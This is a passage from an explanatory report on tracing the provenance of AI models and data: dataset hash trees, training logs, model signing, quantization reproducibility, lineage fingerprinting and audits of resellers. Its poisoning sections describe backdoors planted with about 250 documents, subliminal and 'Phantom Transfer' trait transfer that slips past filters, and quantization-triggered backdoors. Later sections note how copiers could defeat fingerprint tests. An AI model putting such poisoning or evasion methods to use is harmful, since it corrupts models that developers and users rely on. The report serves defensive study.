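The owner could not have invented three hashes that lead to the right root, so photograph 3 must have been in the dataset. The photographer can check this without seeing the other seven photographs. For five billion samples, the proof takes only 33 hashes.

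She now has the hash of photograph 4, which leaks a little information. If she suspects which picture it is and has an identical copy, she can hash that copy and compare the two hashes. The owner can prevent this by adding a separate secret random number to each sample before hashing it, and disclosing only the number for the sample in question.

The proof has two larger limits. It works only for exact copies, so a resized version of photograph 3 would fail. The owner can prove that a sample was present, but an ordinary hash tree provides no short proof that one was absent, so an owner who wants to hide photograph 3 can decline to answer.

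### Recording what training does with each sample

A sample can belong to a dataset and still play no part in training, for example because the developer set it aside for testing. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, built a system called FG-Trac that records what happens to each sample during training. It has three parts:

- **Logging.** FG-Trac gives each person or sample a pseudonym. It then logs whether the sample served for training or testing, when the program processed it, and which version of the model resulted. At chosen points in training, it also calculates a score for how much each sample pushed the model towards or away from particular answers.
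- **Protection.** It arranges the log entries in a hash tree and writes only the root to a blockchain. The entries stay with the operator.
- **Queries.** An authorised person submits a pseudonym and gets back the matching entries with their proofs. The system recomputes the root and withholds the entries if it doesn't match.

Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on a standard set of small images and on two sets of brain scans with personal data such as age. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

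| | CIFAR-10 (pictures) | ABIDE (brain scans) | ADHD-200 (brain scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 60,000 | 871 | 582 |
| Time per epoch without FG-Trac | 9.31 s | 0.53 s | 0.28 s |
| Time per epoch with FG-Trac | 9.47 s | 1.31 s | 0.83 s |
| Accuracy without FG-Trac | 76.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy with FG-Trac | 76.2% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Size of the log | 1.2 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.48 GB |

FG-Trac left accuracy practically unchanged. It slowed training by under 2% on the pictures, but training on the brain scans took two and a half to three times as long. The finished models ran as fast as before. Chen and colleagues could retrieve the full history of every sample, and all the roots matched. For one participant in ADHD-200, they could see the person's role in the dataset, the last epoch that used the person's record, and the 22 other participants whose predictions it had supported.

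These models are small, and the overhead might be very different for a large one. The log for CIFAR-10 is roughly 200 bytes per picture per epoch. At that rate, one pass through five billion pictures would produce about a terabyte, which is practical to store. The scores are harder to scale, because the resources they need grow with the number of samples multiplied by the size of the model. A developer of a large model could keep the log and leave out the scores.

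The pseudonyms protect users less than they appear to, because each is a plain hash of the user's identifier. Anyone with a list of likely identifiers can hash them all and find the matches. Hashing a secret random number along with each identifier would help here too.

The matching roots show that the software works when nobody interferes. Chen and colleagues state that FG-Trac does not cover an operator who bypasses or suppresses the logging before the root reaches the blockchain. Such an operator could train on a stolen dataset with logging switched off, and every remaining entry would still pass verification. Chen and colleagues suggest using protected hardware, which would have to attest that the logging software was running.

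### LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows how hard forward tracing can be. The Stanford Internet Observatory had identified 1,008 images showing child sexual abuse, but someone then had to find every copy of the dataset and every model trained on it.

LAION, the German non-profit that published LAION-5B, could withdraw only what it controlled. It took the dataset offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The new version left out 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and child-protection organisations. The lists contained hashes, so LAION's staff could find the links without looking at the pictures. The same month, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, from its Hugging Face page. It described this as a planned retirement of old research models.

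Many copies of the data and models stayed in circulation. LAION could not recall the original list from people who had downloaded it, or delete the pictures they had collected with it. Other users re-uploaded their own copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face. No one had a full list of the models that hobbyists and companies had made by fine-tuning or merging versions of Stable Diffusion.

Hash trees alone would not have solved this. Stable Diffusion's developers used selected parts of LAION-5B, and a subset has a different root hash from the full dataset. The developers would have had to record which snapshot their subset came from, and everyone who built on their model would have had to name that model. An AI bill of materials can record both facts, but someone has to fill it in before anyone knows of a problem.

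Even a complete list would have included some models that had not learned from the abuse images, because some developers filtered the data before training.

### Data that passes inspection

Even a thorough inspection of a dataset may not be a substitute for knowing where it came from. Checking LAION-5B's pictures against lists of known abuse images, for example, finds only images that somebody has already reported. Deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants samples that change how a model behaves, is even harder to find.

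In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included planted documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 were enough at every size, although the largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest, and they made up only 0.00016% of its text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

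If 250 of the 250 million documents in a training set are poisoned, a spot check is unlikely to find any of them. A team that reads 100,000 documents at random has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and would have to read about three million for a 95% chance.

The behaviour in this experiment was harmless, and the result may not hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. A program could have found the planted documents by searching for the gibberish they contained, but an attacker can choose something less obvious.

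In some cases, inspecting training data may not reveal the traits it passes to a model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. Neither people nor AI classifiers could find the trait in the data.

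The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the numbers carry a statistical trace that only a closely related model picks up. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) attributed the effect to a few places in the text where models with different traits would have chosen different words. It also found the effect fragile, since rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

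Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) later adapted the idea in *Phantom Transfer* into a poisoning attack that uses ordinary text instead of numbers. It worked across different models, including GPT-4.1. Having another model paraphrase every sample did not stop it, and neither did filters designed by people who knew how the data had been poisoned. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the experiments used different kinds of data, but developers can't rely on paraphrasing as a defence.

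A record of sources gives the developer information that isn't in the text. For example, if it names the model that wrote each set of samples, the developer can leave out samples from models that have known faults or are closely related to the one in training. The record can be false, for example if a supplier sells AI-written text as human work. It also won't show that a reputable website has been hosting poisoned pages. But once somebody finds one bad document, the developer can look up its source, remove everything else that came from there, and identify the models trained on that data.

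## How is a model file marked so that changes show?

A trained model reaches its users as a folder of files. The publisher identifies the files by their hashes, since they have no serial numbers, and protects the hashes with a digital signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this in April 2025. The tool comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and its developers work at Google, Nvidia and the AI security company HiddenLayer.

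### Signing a model with three files

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. It treats the whole folder as one unit:

1. The publisher's program hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes the file names and their hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The publisher posts the manifest and signature as one small extra file, and the model's own files stay as they were.
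5. Before loading the model, a user's program checks the signature, hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose the builder of the inspection camera signs a model that has three files. Later, someone changes a single weight from 0.137 to 0.138 in the copy on a factory's server. With invented hashes of four characters, the comparison looks like this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the factory's copy |
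|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5e1b | c07a |
| Configuration | 91d4 | 91d4 |
| Labels | 2af8 | 2af8 |

The check fails, and the comparison shows which file changed, though not which weight. The intruder could write c07a into the manifest, but then the builder's signature would no longer match. Signing the altered manifest with a different key would work only if the factory's program did not check whose key it was.

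However, a model that the builder signed last year would still pass the check, because its signature is genuine. To catch an old version swapped in for a new one, the factory has to record which version it expects.

Deleting a file also counts as a change. In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), an engineer signs one of IBM's Granite language models, deletes its configuration file and runs the check again, and it fails. Red Hat also says the publisher shouldn't just sign each file separately, because somebody could then combine genuine files from different versions, such as this year's weights with last year's labels, and each file would still pass.

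### An account instead of a long-lived key

A publisher that signs with an ordinary private key has to keep it secret for years, and users need a reliable way to get the matching public key. The OpenSSF tool allows this, but by default it uses Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process:

1. A developer or an automated training system logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub.
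2. The signing program makes a new pair of keys, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the account.
3. The program signs the manifest. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so nobody has to store the private key afterwards.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public append-only log, and the publisher posts a proof of the entry with the model.

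A user tells the checking program which account and which identity provider to expect. A valid signature from any other account then fails.

The log shows that the signature was made during the short time the certificate was valid, so users can still check the model years later. It also lets a company look for signatures made in its name without its permission. Sigstore gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as the company's own. The log does not prevent this, and it exposes the insider only if someone at the company monitors the log.

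Anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner, so users of this system must guard a login instead of a key. The public log also shows outsiders who signs and when. A company that wants to keep this private can run its own copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders cannot watch the log for suspicious entries.

### Who signs their models

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. Customers see a "Signed" badge and can check the signature themselves with Nvidia's public certificate. Keeping one copy of the certificate is safer than downloading it with each model, because an intruder who controlled the site could replace the model, signature and certificate together.

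Meta's Llama 3.1 is one of the models with a badge. Nvidia's signature on it shows that Nvidia published this copy, but not that the copy matches what Meta trained. Nvidia signs a model just before publishing it, so the signature does not cover anything that happened earlier.

IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models that it publishes on Hugging Face. It is unclear how many other models on the site are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three other sites, but it appeared more than a year before the OpenSSF tool was ready. No later count seems to be public.

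### Malicious uploads and reused names

Signing alone would not have stopped the roughly one hundred malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face in early 2024, because the uploaders could have added valid signatures. A signature helps if the user accepts models only from a list of known publishers. This rule blocks strangers and impostors, but for now it also blocks many harmless models whose authors don't sign.

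A safer file format is a more direct defence. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. The newer safetensors format holds only data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that 6.6% of those with published weights used safetensors. The format probably accounts for a much larger share of downloads, because large developers tend to use it. Hugging Face also scans uploads, but in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the scanner had missed.

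Signing would have been more useful against the reuse of account names. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after a developer deleted an account, someone else could register the name and publish a different model at the old address. Software that fetched the model by its address would receive the new one without a warning.

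The researchers needed only a free account under an abandoned name. Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still listed models under such names, and the researchers got their own code to run in test deployments on both services. Google has since begun scanning its catalogue for models under abandoned names.

A check against the original publisher's signature would have caught the switch, because the new owner of the name does not have the old owner's key or login. Checking the file against a recorded hash of the expected model would also have worked, even if nobody had signed the model. But if a Sigstore identity is an email address whose domain expires, the next owner of the domain may be able to sign as the previous owner.

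### Checking very large files

Larger models take longer to hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. At that speed, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) similarly gives "several minutes" for a model of that size. The delay hardly matters for a single download, but it does for a company that starts new servers all day and wants to check the model each time.

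The usual methods are slow because they process a file in order, and each step needs the result of the previous one. They also need the model in the server's main memory. Some systems load a model straight from storage into the GPU, so a conventional check would require them to send it through main memory first.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the model after it has reached the GPU:

1. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of small GPU programs hash different blocks at the same time.
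2. It combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, as in the hash tree for a dataset.
3. It puts this hash into the signed record's format and checks the publisher's signature, also on the GPU.

A model's layers usually lie scattered around GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to deal with this.

| Method | Extra memory for GPT2-XL | Speed and other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all layers into one block, then hash it | 8,623 MB, the size of the model | Slightly slower than hashing in place |
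| Hash each layer separately | 54 MB | Usually the slowest, but gives a hash for every layer |
| Hash the layers in place | 54 MB | Usually the fastest |

Separate hashes are useful after fine-tuning that is supposed to change only a few layers, because they show whether the others stayed the same.

Hashing in place was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the same calculation on an ordinary processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash method that ordinary processors handle slowly. Many ordinary processors have special circuits for the more common SHA-256, so the gain for that method was smaller, at most about 30 times on the main test card and 52 times on an Nvidia A100.

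Sentry can also check training data. Training shuffles the samples, so Sentry uses a type of hash that gives the same result whatever order the samples arrive in. In a test with small images, checking took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing data, compared with 41% on an ordinary processor.

The largest model in these tests was GPT2-XL, which is tiny by current standards, and Sentry runs only on Nvidia GPUs. The tests also compared Sentry with a program that hashes a file in sequence, on a processor with 64 cores. Splitting the file among the cores would probably have narrowed the gap, and the OpenSSF tool can already hash large files in pieces.

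Checking a model on the GPU also improves security. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an intruder might alter a model after it is checked in main memory but before it reaches the GPU. Hashing the model on the GPU removes most of that opportunity, provided that the checking program is trustworthy, which Gan and Ghodsi assume.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature reveals only changes that happen after signing. If someone has poisoned the training data, the publisher may sign the finished model in good faith, and every later check will succeed. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern's sabotage of AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a reason to check signatures. But ByteDance said in 2024 that the intern had interfered with training, so a signature on the finished model would have been valid.

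For ordinary software, outsiders can sometimes check a publisher's work by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that more than 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system pass this test. The test does not work for a large model because a second training run gives different weights, so a mismatch proves nothing.

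Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, should be easier to repeat because it involves no training and takes far less time. The quantized file also needs checking, because it often comes from someone other than the original developer, and the developer's signature does not cover it.

Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, in August 2026. They excluded two that contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded all the information needed to reproduce its file exactly:

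| Information | Repositories that provide it |
|---|---|
| Original weights and any calibration data, at least by the broader of two rules | 148 of 198 |
| Release of the quantization software | 19 of 198 |
| Compiler, processor type and rounding settings | 0 of 198 |

The last row matters because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and computes 1.2 × 1.3 + 0.08. If it rounds after each step, it gets 1.6 and then 1.7. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.6. Some builds of llama.cpp, the most common quantization program for this format, round after each step, and others round only at the end. This difference can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores.

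The result of 0 out of 198 describes what publishers disclose, and the files themselves may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models, they could match one file. After they added the right rounding setting and the precision of each part of the model, they matched seven on ordinary PC processors and five on an Arm processor. The eighth file came from an older release of the software, and they never found the settings that produced it.

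A model's calibration file contains statistics that a program uses to identify which weights matter most. An attempt to recreate this file for one model used the same text and software release, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. Publishers therefore need to supply the file itself.

Much of this would be easy to fix. Turning off the combined calculation gave identical files on both types of processor for all four quantization methods in the main test, with almost no loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not turn it off by default.

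Until publishers record such settings, harmless differences can hide tampering. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, up to about two million small random changes would have been indistinguishable from the effects of an honest rebuild. Someone who controlled the quantization could choose the changes more carefully. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the weights for one word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks detected the change, though an exact comparison of hashes would have.

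Exact rebuilding also misses one kind of attack. Other researchers have prepared full-precision models that behave normally until someone quantizes them. The quantization itself is done correctly, so the rebuilt file matches the malicious one.

### Signed records of how a model was made

Outsiders can't repeat the training, so they need evidence from when it took place. Google (2023) proposed using SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for signed build records. The system that builds a program writes and signs the record, which lists all the inputs.

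Such a record for the camera's model would not show that someone had poisoned the base model. But if the poisoning was discovered a year later, the builder could search its records for the base model's hash and find every affected camera.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every model must pass before a company trains it further or uses it. The gate checks the model's signatures, build record and file format, and scans its files for malicious code. It then admits the model, blocks it, or holds it for a person to examine.

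In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate holds the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. The researchers have not yet tested the gate, and they acknowledge that a subtle backdoor could get through. They plan to measure how many harmless models it holds up, which will probably determine whether companies tolerate it.

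Hardware attestation would make it harder for whoever controls the training system to fake the build record. Training would run in a protected part of the machine, and the hardware would sign a statement of which program had run on which data. Nvidia's confidential mode provides part of this, but Asad and Grunseid measured its overhead for training on only eight GPUs, and large training runs use thousands. Spoczynski and Melara want to add hardware attestation to their own GPU checks, but in October 2025 they were still waiting for hardware that could extend Intel's protection to the GPU.

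Attestation also does not solve the poisoning problem. It can show that an approved program ran on the stated inputs, but not that the program was correct, as Liu and Tsai note about quantization. It also can't show that the data is clean, because the hardware will report the correct hash of a poisoned dataset.

The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI (2025), arranges these measures in three levels of maturity. This table applies them to the camera:

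| Level | What the builder signs | What a factory can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The model files | The files are the ones the builder released |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Also the links to the base model, datasets and other inputs | Which inputs the builder says it used, and whether their publishers signed them |
| 3. Structured attestations and policy integration | Also machine-readable claims, such as test results | Whether the model meets the factory's own rules, without a person reading documents |

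Nvidia's catalogue is at the first level. Even at the third, a factory cannot tell from the signature whether a test result is true.

### AI bills of materials

IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists six areas that an AI bill of materials covers: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Most of this may already be on a model card, but a card on Hugging Face is ordinary text that software can't reliably interpret. If a dataset turns out to be flawed, a company with 500 models would have to read 500 cards to find which ones used it, but it could search 500 bills of materials in seconds.

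Ngo, who works at Microsoft, recommends making the list in stages. The developer records the data's source and licence after preparing it, the settings and library versions during training, and the hashes of the final files at release. Each retraining requires an update. A list made only at release would depend on people's memories of the earlier stages.

A company that uses someone else's model usually has to reconstruct the list from the model card, the code and the files. Ngo writes that the list for a closed model may contain only the vendor's name, a version number and a hash. Ngo also reports that tools for collecting the information automatically are immature.

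Nobody seems to have measured how complete finished AI bills of materials are. The closest evidence is Liu and Tsai's survey of 198 repositories of quantized models. From the files and model cards, an outsider could identify the release of the quantization software for about one in ten repositories, and the compiler for none. These models were among the most popular of their kind, so less popular ones are unlikely to have better records. The survey did not examine what publishers recorded about training data.

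### A signed chain from training data to output

All the signatures so far concern files. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the files, and so cannot hash them. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records that would reach the individual answer. In the version of March 2026, it has five links:

1. **Training data.** The developer signs the root of a hash tree that covers every document.
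2. **Weights.** The developer signs the hash of the model and includes the hash of the first record.
3. **Quantization.** If somebody quantizes the model, a further record gives the hashes of both versions and of the program, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer.
4. **Deployment.** The provider signs a record that links the model on a particular server to a new key. It can include an attestation from the hardware.
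5. **Output.** The server uses that key to sign each answer, together with the time and the hashes of the question and the model.

A customer who doubted an answer would first check its signature, then follow the hashes back through the deployment record and the weights to the training data. The provider could not later deny having given that answer to that question. If the provider had switched to a cheaper model without telling the customer, the hash in the signed answer should have changed.

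But the provider's own system writes that hash. A dishonest provider could run the cheaper model and keep signing with the hash of the better one, unless protected hardware controlled the key and signed only for the better one. The signature also does not prove that statements in the training record are true, such as whether all the data was properly licensed. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who obtained the provider's main key could forge the whole chain.

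The quantization record identifies the program by its hash but does not describe how to build an equivalent one. Liu and Tsai note that the record need not identify the calibration file, and they warn that a carefully targeted change could stay within the permitted rounding errors.

The March version also links each set of weights to one training record and has no field for a parent model. The camera's model came from a base model that another organisation had trained, and the chain has no obvious place for that organisation's records. The chain would suit a model that one company trained from scratch better than it would suit the many models on public hubs that are derived from other models.

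The proposal is far from being a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted this one as an individual, and Liu and Tsai report that the second version, dated 26 August 2026, was still outside all of the IETF's publication streams. Drafts expire within six months, so this one will lapse in late February 2027 unless Sharif renews it or the IETF takes it up.

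## Can a model's origin be established when its records are missing?

Few models come with a signed history, and a company that copied someone else's model has no reason to write one. An investigator may have only the model itself to go on, and there are two things to find out:

- Does this model descend from that one? A company may say that it trained a model from scratch when it really fine-tuned a competitor's.
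- Is this online service running the model it advertises? A provider can charge for a large model and answer with a cheaper one.

Most tests for either question use a model fingerprint, a pattern in a model's weights or outputs that can link that model to another.

### Comparing weights

An investigator who has the files for both a model and its suspected source can compare their weights directly. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little.

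Cisco released a free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. It first compares the descriptions of the two models' architectures, which settles the easy cases in milliseconds. If the result is unclear, it compares the weights in five ways:

- the geometric relationships between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or parts of words)
- the sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how often each token occurred in training
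- the normalisation layers, small layers that keep the values inside a network in a stable range
- how the overall strength of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the individual weights in a sample of matching layers

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and counts models as related if they score 0.70 or more. It ignores similarities in vocabulary because unrelated models often use the same vocabulary.

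Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, including many difficult ones. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports a precision of 98.1% (the share of reported links that are real) and a recall of 94.6% (the share of real links that the kit found). These figures imply three missed links and one false alarm. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers, but that explains a missed link better than a false alarm. The test was also small, so one false alarm in 56 unrelated pairs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

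A single measure of similarity can mislead. In January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, who runs a Korean AI company, accused a competitor, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found that parts of the two models' normalisation layers were 96.8% similar. Upstage was competing in a national programme that required models trained from scratch, and Digital Today reported that the first evaluation would eliminate one of the five teams.

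Weights in normalisation layers often start at 1 and stay positive, so unrelated layers can look alike. For example, the weights (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) score 0.98 on cosine similarity, a common measure of likeness, although the largest weight in the first layer is in the same position as the smallest in the second. Upstage responded to the accusation the next day by disclosing the model's full training record at a public session. A company without such a record would have found the accusation much harder to answer.

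### Comparing answers

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, an investigator can still compare its answers with another model's. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same unfinished sentences and count how often both continue with the same token.

Unrelated models often choose the same token too. Among the smaller models in the study, two separately trained models did so 33% of the time on average, and the most similar pair did so 64% of the time. The test therefore needs control models that are similar in purpose to the candidate parent but known to be unrelated to the suspect model.

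Suppose an investigator uses 1,000 prompts and three controls, with these invented results:

| Model compared with the suspect | Prompts with the same next token | p-value for the candidate's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate parent | 520 | |
| Control A | 470 | 0.013 |
| Control B | 410 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Control C | 330 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The calculation for control A goes like this:

1. **Null hypothesis.** If the suspect and the candidate are independent, they should agree no more than unrelated models do. The null hypothesis is therefore that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with control A.
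2. **Difference.** The candidate leads by 52% − 47%, or 5 percentage points.
3. **Expected noise.** The average of the two rates is 49.5%, so the standard error is √(2 × 0.495 × 0.505 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.24 points. The lead is 2.24 times as large as this.
4. **p-value.** If the true rates were equal, a lead at least this large would occur in about 1.3% of random sets of prompts.

The investigator repeats this for the other controls. Since three comparisons give three chances of a false alarm, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2, and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, so under this test the suspect counts as a descendant of the candidate. With only 500 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value for control A would be 0.057, which is too high for the test to show a link.

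A p-value of 0.013 means that chance in the selection of prompts is a poor explanation for the candidate's lead. It does not mean that descent is 98.7% likely, and the two models may still be similar for some other reason.

Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Precision was close to 100% when they tested one suspected parent instead of searching among many. But the test needs well-chosen controls. With four picked at random, precision fell to 55% for a group of general-purpose models and below 10% for a more varied group. Adding prompts also lowered precision, because the test picked up slight similarities between unrelated models.

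*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the test fails. Two Pythia 1.4B research models were trained separately on nearly the same text. They agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1%. The test would have linked the two independent models with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from text that both models had probably seen in training, which may have strengthened the false match, but investigators will often encounter models trained on the same websites.

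### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. Language models memorize recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, and developers normally shuffle the data at random. If another model was trained independently on the same texts, how well it memorized each one should therefore be unrelated to the order in which the first model was trained on them.

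The original developer runs the test as follows:

1. Take a random sample of the training texts and note when the original model saw each one.
2. Measure how probable each text is according to the suspect model, and subtract the result for a model known to be independent. This corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these values and the training order.

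The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original training run. If the hypothesis is true and the data was properly shuffled, any correlation is due to chance, so the p-value gives the exact risk of a false alarm.

The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 could plausibly arise by chance with 10,000 texts (p = 0.16), but almost never would with a million (p ≈ 10⁻²³).

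The researchers tested over 40 descendants of the Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. They also found that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was almost certainly trained on a different version of the dataset than the one listed in its documentation.

The test works best if the suspect service reveals the probability of each token. If it returns only text, the investigator can estimate the probabilities from its answers. In a trial with one OLMo model, a single answer per prompt was enough for a p-value of 0.00016. The researchers estimated that testing a commercial service would cost about $180, based on May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

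The maker of the suspect model does not have to supply any records, but the original developer must have kept the order of its own training data. Many developers won't publish that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing it for just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

| | Cisco's kit | Next-token agreement | Training order |
|---|---|---|---|
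| Access to the suspect | Its weights | Its answers | Token probabilities, or answers |
| What else it needs | The other model's weights or stored fingerprint | Answers from the candidate and controls | The original training data in order |
| Tested on | 111 pairs | Over 600 models | Over 40 descendants |
| Real links missed | 3 of 55 | 10–20% | Six weak results |
| False links | 1 of 56 unrelated pairs | 5–10% of reported links | Set by the chosen p-value, if the data was shuffled |

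### Fine-tuning, merging, distillation and disguise

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a fingerprint but rarely removes it. Cisco's kit recognised every fine-tuned or quantized model in its test. Heavier training can hide the origin, but Nikolić and colleagues argue that this would cost nearly as much as training a new model. Similarly, Kuditipudi and colleagues note that the three Pythia descendants with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting the kind of text the original model learned from. Both arguments are reasonable if the copier wants to save money, but someone who needs the model for one narrow task may not mind the damage.

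Merging causes a different problem. When there are several possible parents, Nikolić and colleagues' test identifies one only if the suspect model's outputs match that parent's significantly more often than they match any other model's. If someone averages two models and the result resembles both equally, the test will identify neither. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested some averaged models, but these combined fine-tuned versions of the same original.

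In distillation, a new model learns from another model's answers and may not inherit any of its weights. *Cisco Introduces Model Provenance Kit to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Cisco still counts distillation as descent, so its definition includes cases that comparing weights can't reliably detect. Cisco acknowledges that the distilled models its kit missed show a basic limit of the method.

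Origin tests have largely not been tried against deliberate disguise. Nikolić and colleagues say that someone who knows about their test could defeat it by altering a model's answers, and they leave defences to future work. A newer test, *Stemma* (2026), assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to detect or filter the test questions. The training-order test gives exact p-values, but these limit only false accusations, so a copier who removes the signal will pass.

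### A fingerprint and a signature as evidence

A fingerprint suggests a model's ancestry, even if the original publisher never signed anything. It may still connect a signed model with a fine-tuned version, which the signature no longer matches because it identifies only the exact file. But a fingerprint cannot show that a file is free of tampering, because a copy with a backdoor may have almost the same weights as the original.

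The two methods also differ greatly in how often they produce false matches. Suppose a company learns that a base model is poisoned, and 10 of the 1,000 models it uses descend from that one. At the error rates in Cisco's test, the kit would flag nine or ten of the descendants and about 18 of the other models, so only about a third of the flagged models would be real descendants. The share would probably be higher in practice, because Cisco chose unrelated pairs that were hard to classify. Searching by hash would produce practically no false matches, but it would find only unmodified copies.

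A fingerprint match is therefore a good reason to ask for training records. It is stronger evidence when different kinds of tests agree, but weak evidence for a lawsuit if it comes from one test with poorly chosen controls.

### Audits of online services

Many customers reach commercial models through resellers, which may be cheaper than the official service or available in countries where it is not. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They audited three of the resellers, testing eight models on each with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that compares a service's answers with those of known models.

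Of the 24 services tested, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. On services where the researchers knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If it wrongly flags 3% of honest services, it would flag fewer than one in 24 on average, so tool error is unlikely to explain most of the 11 mismatches.

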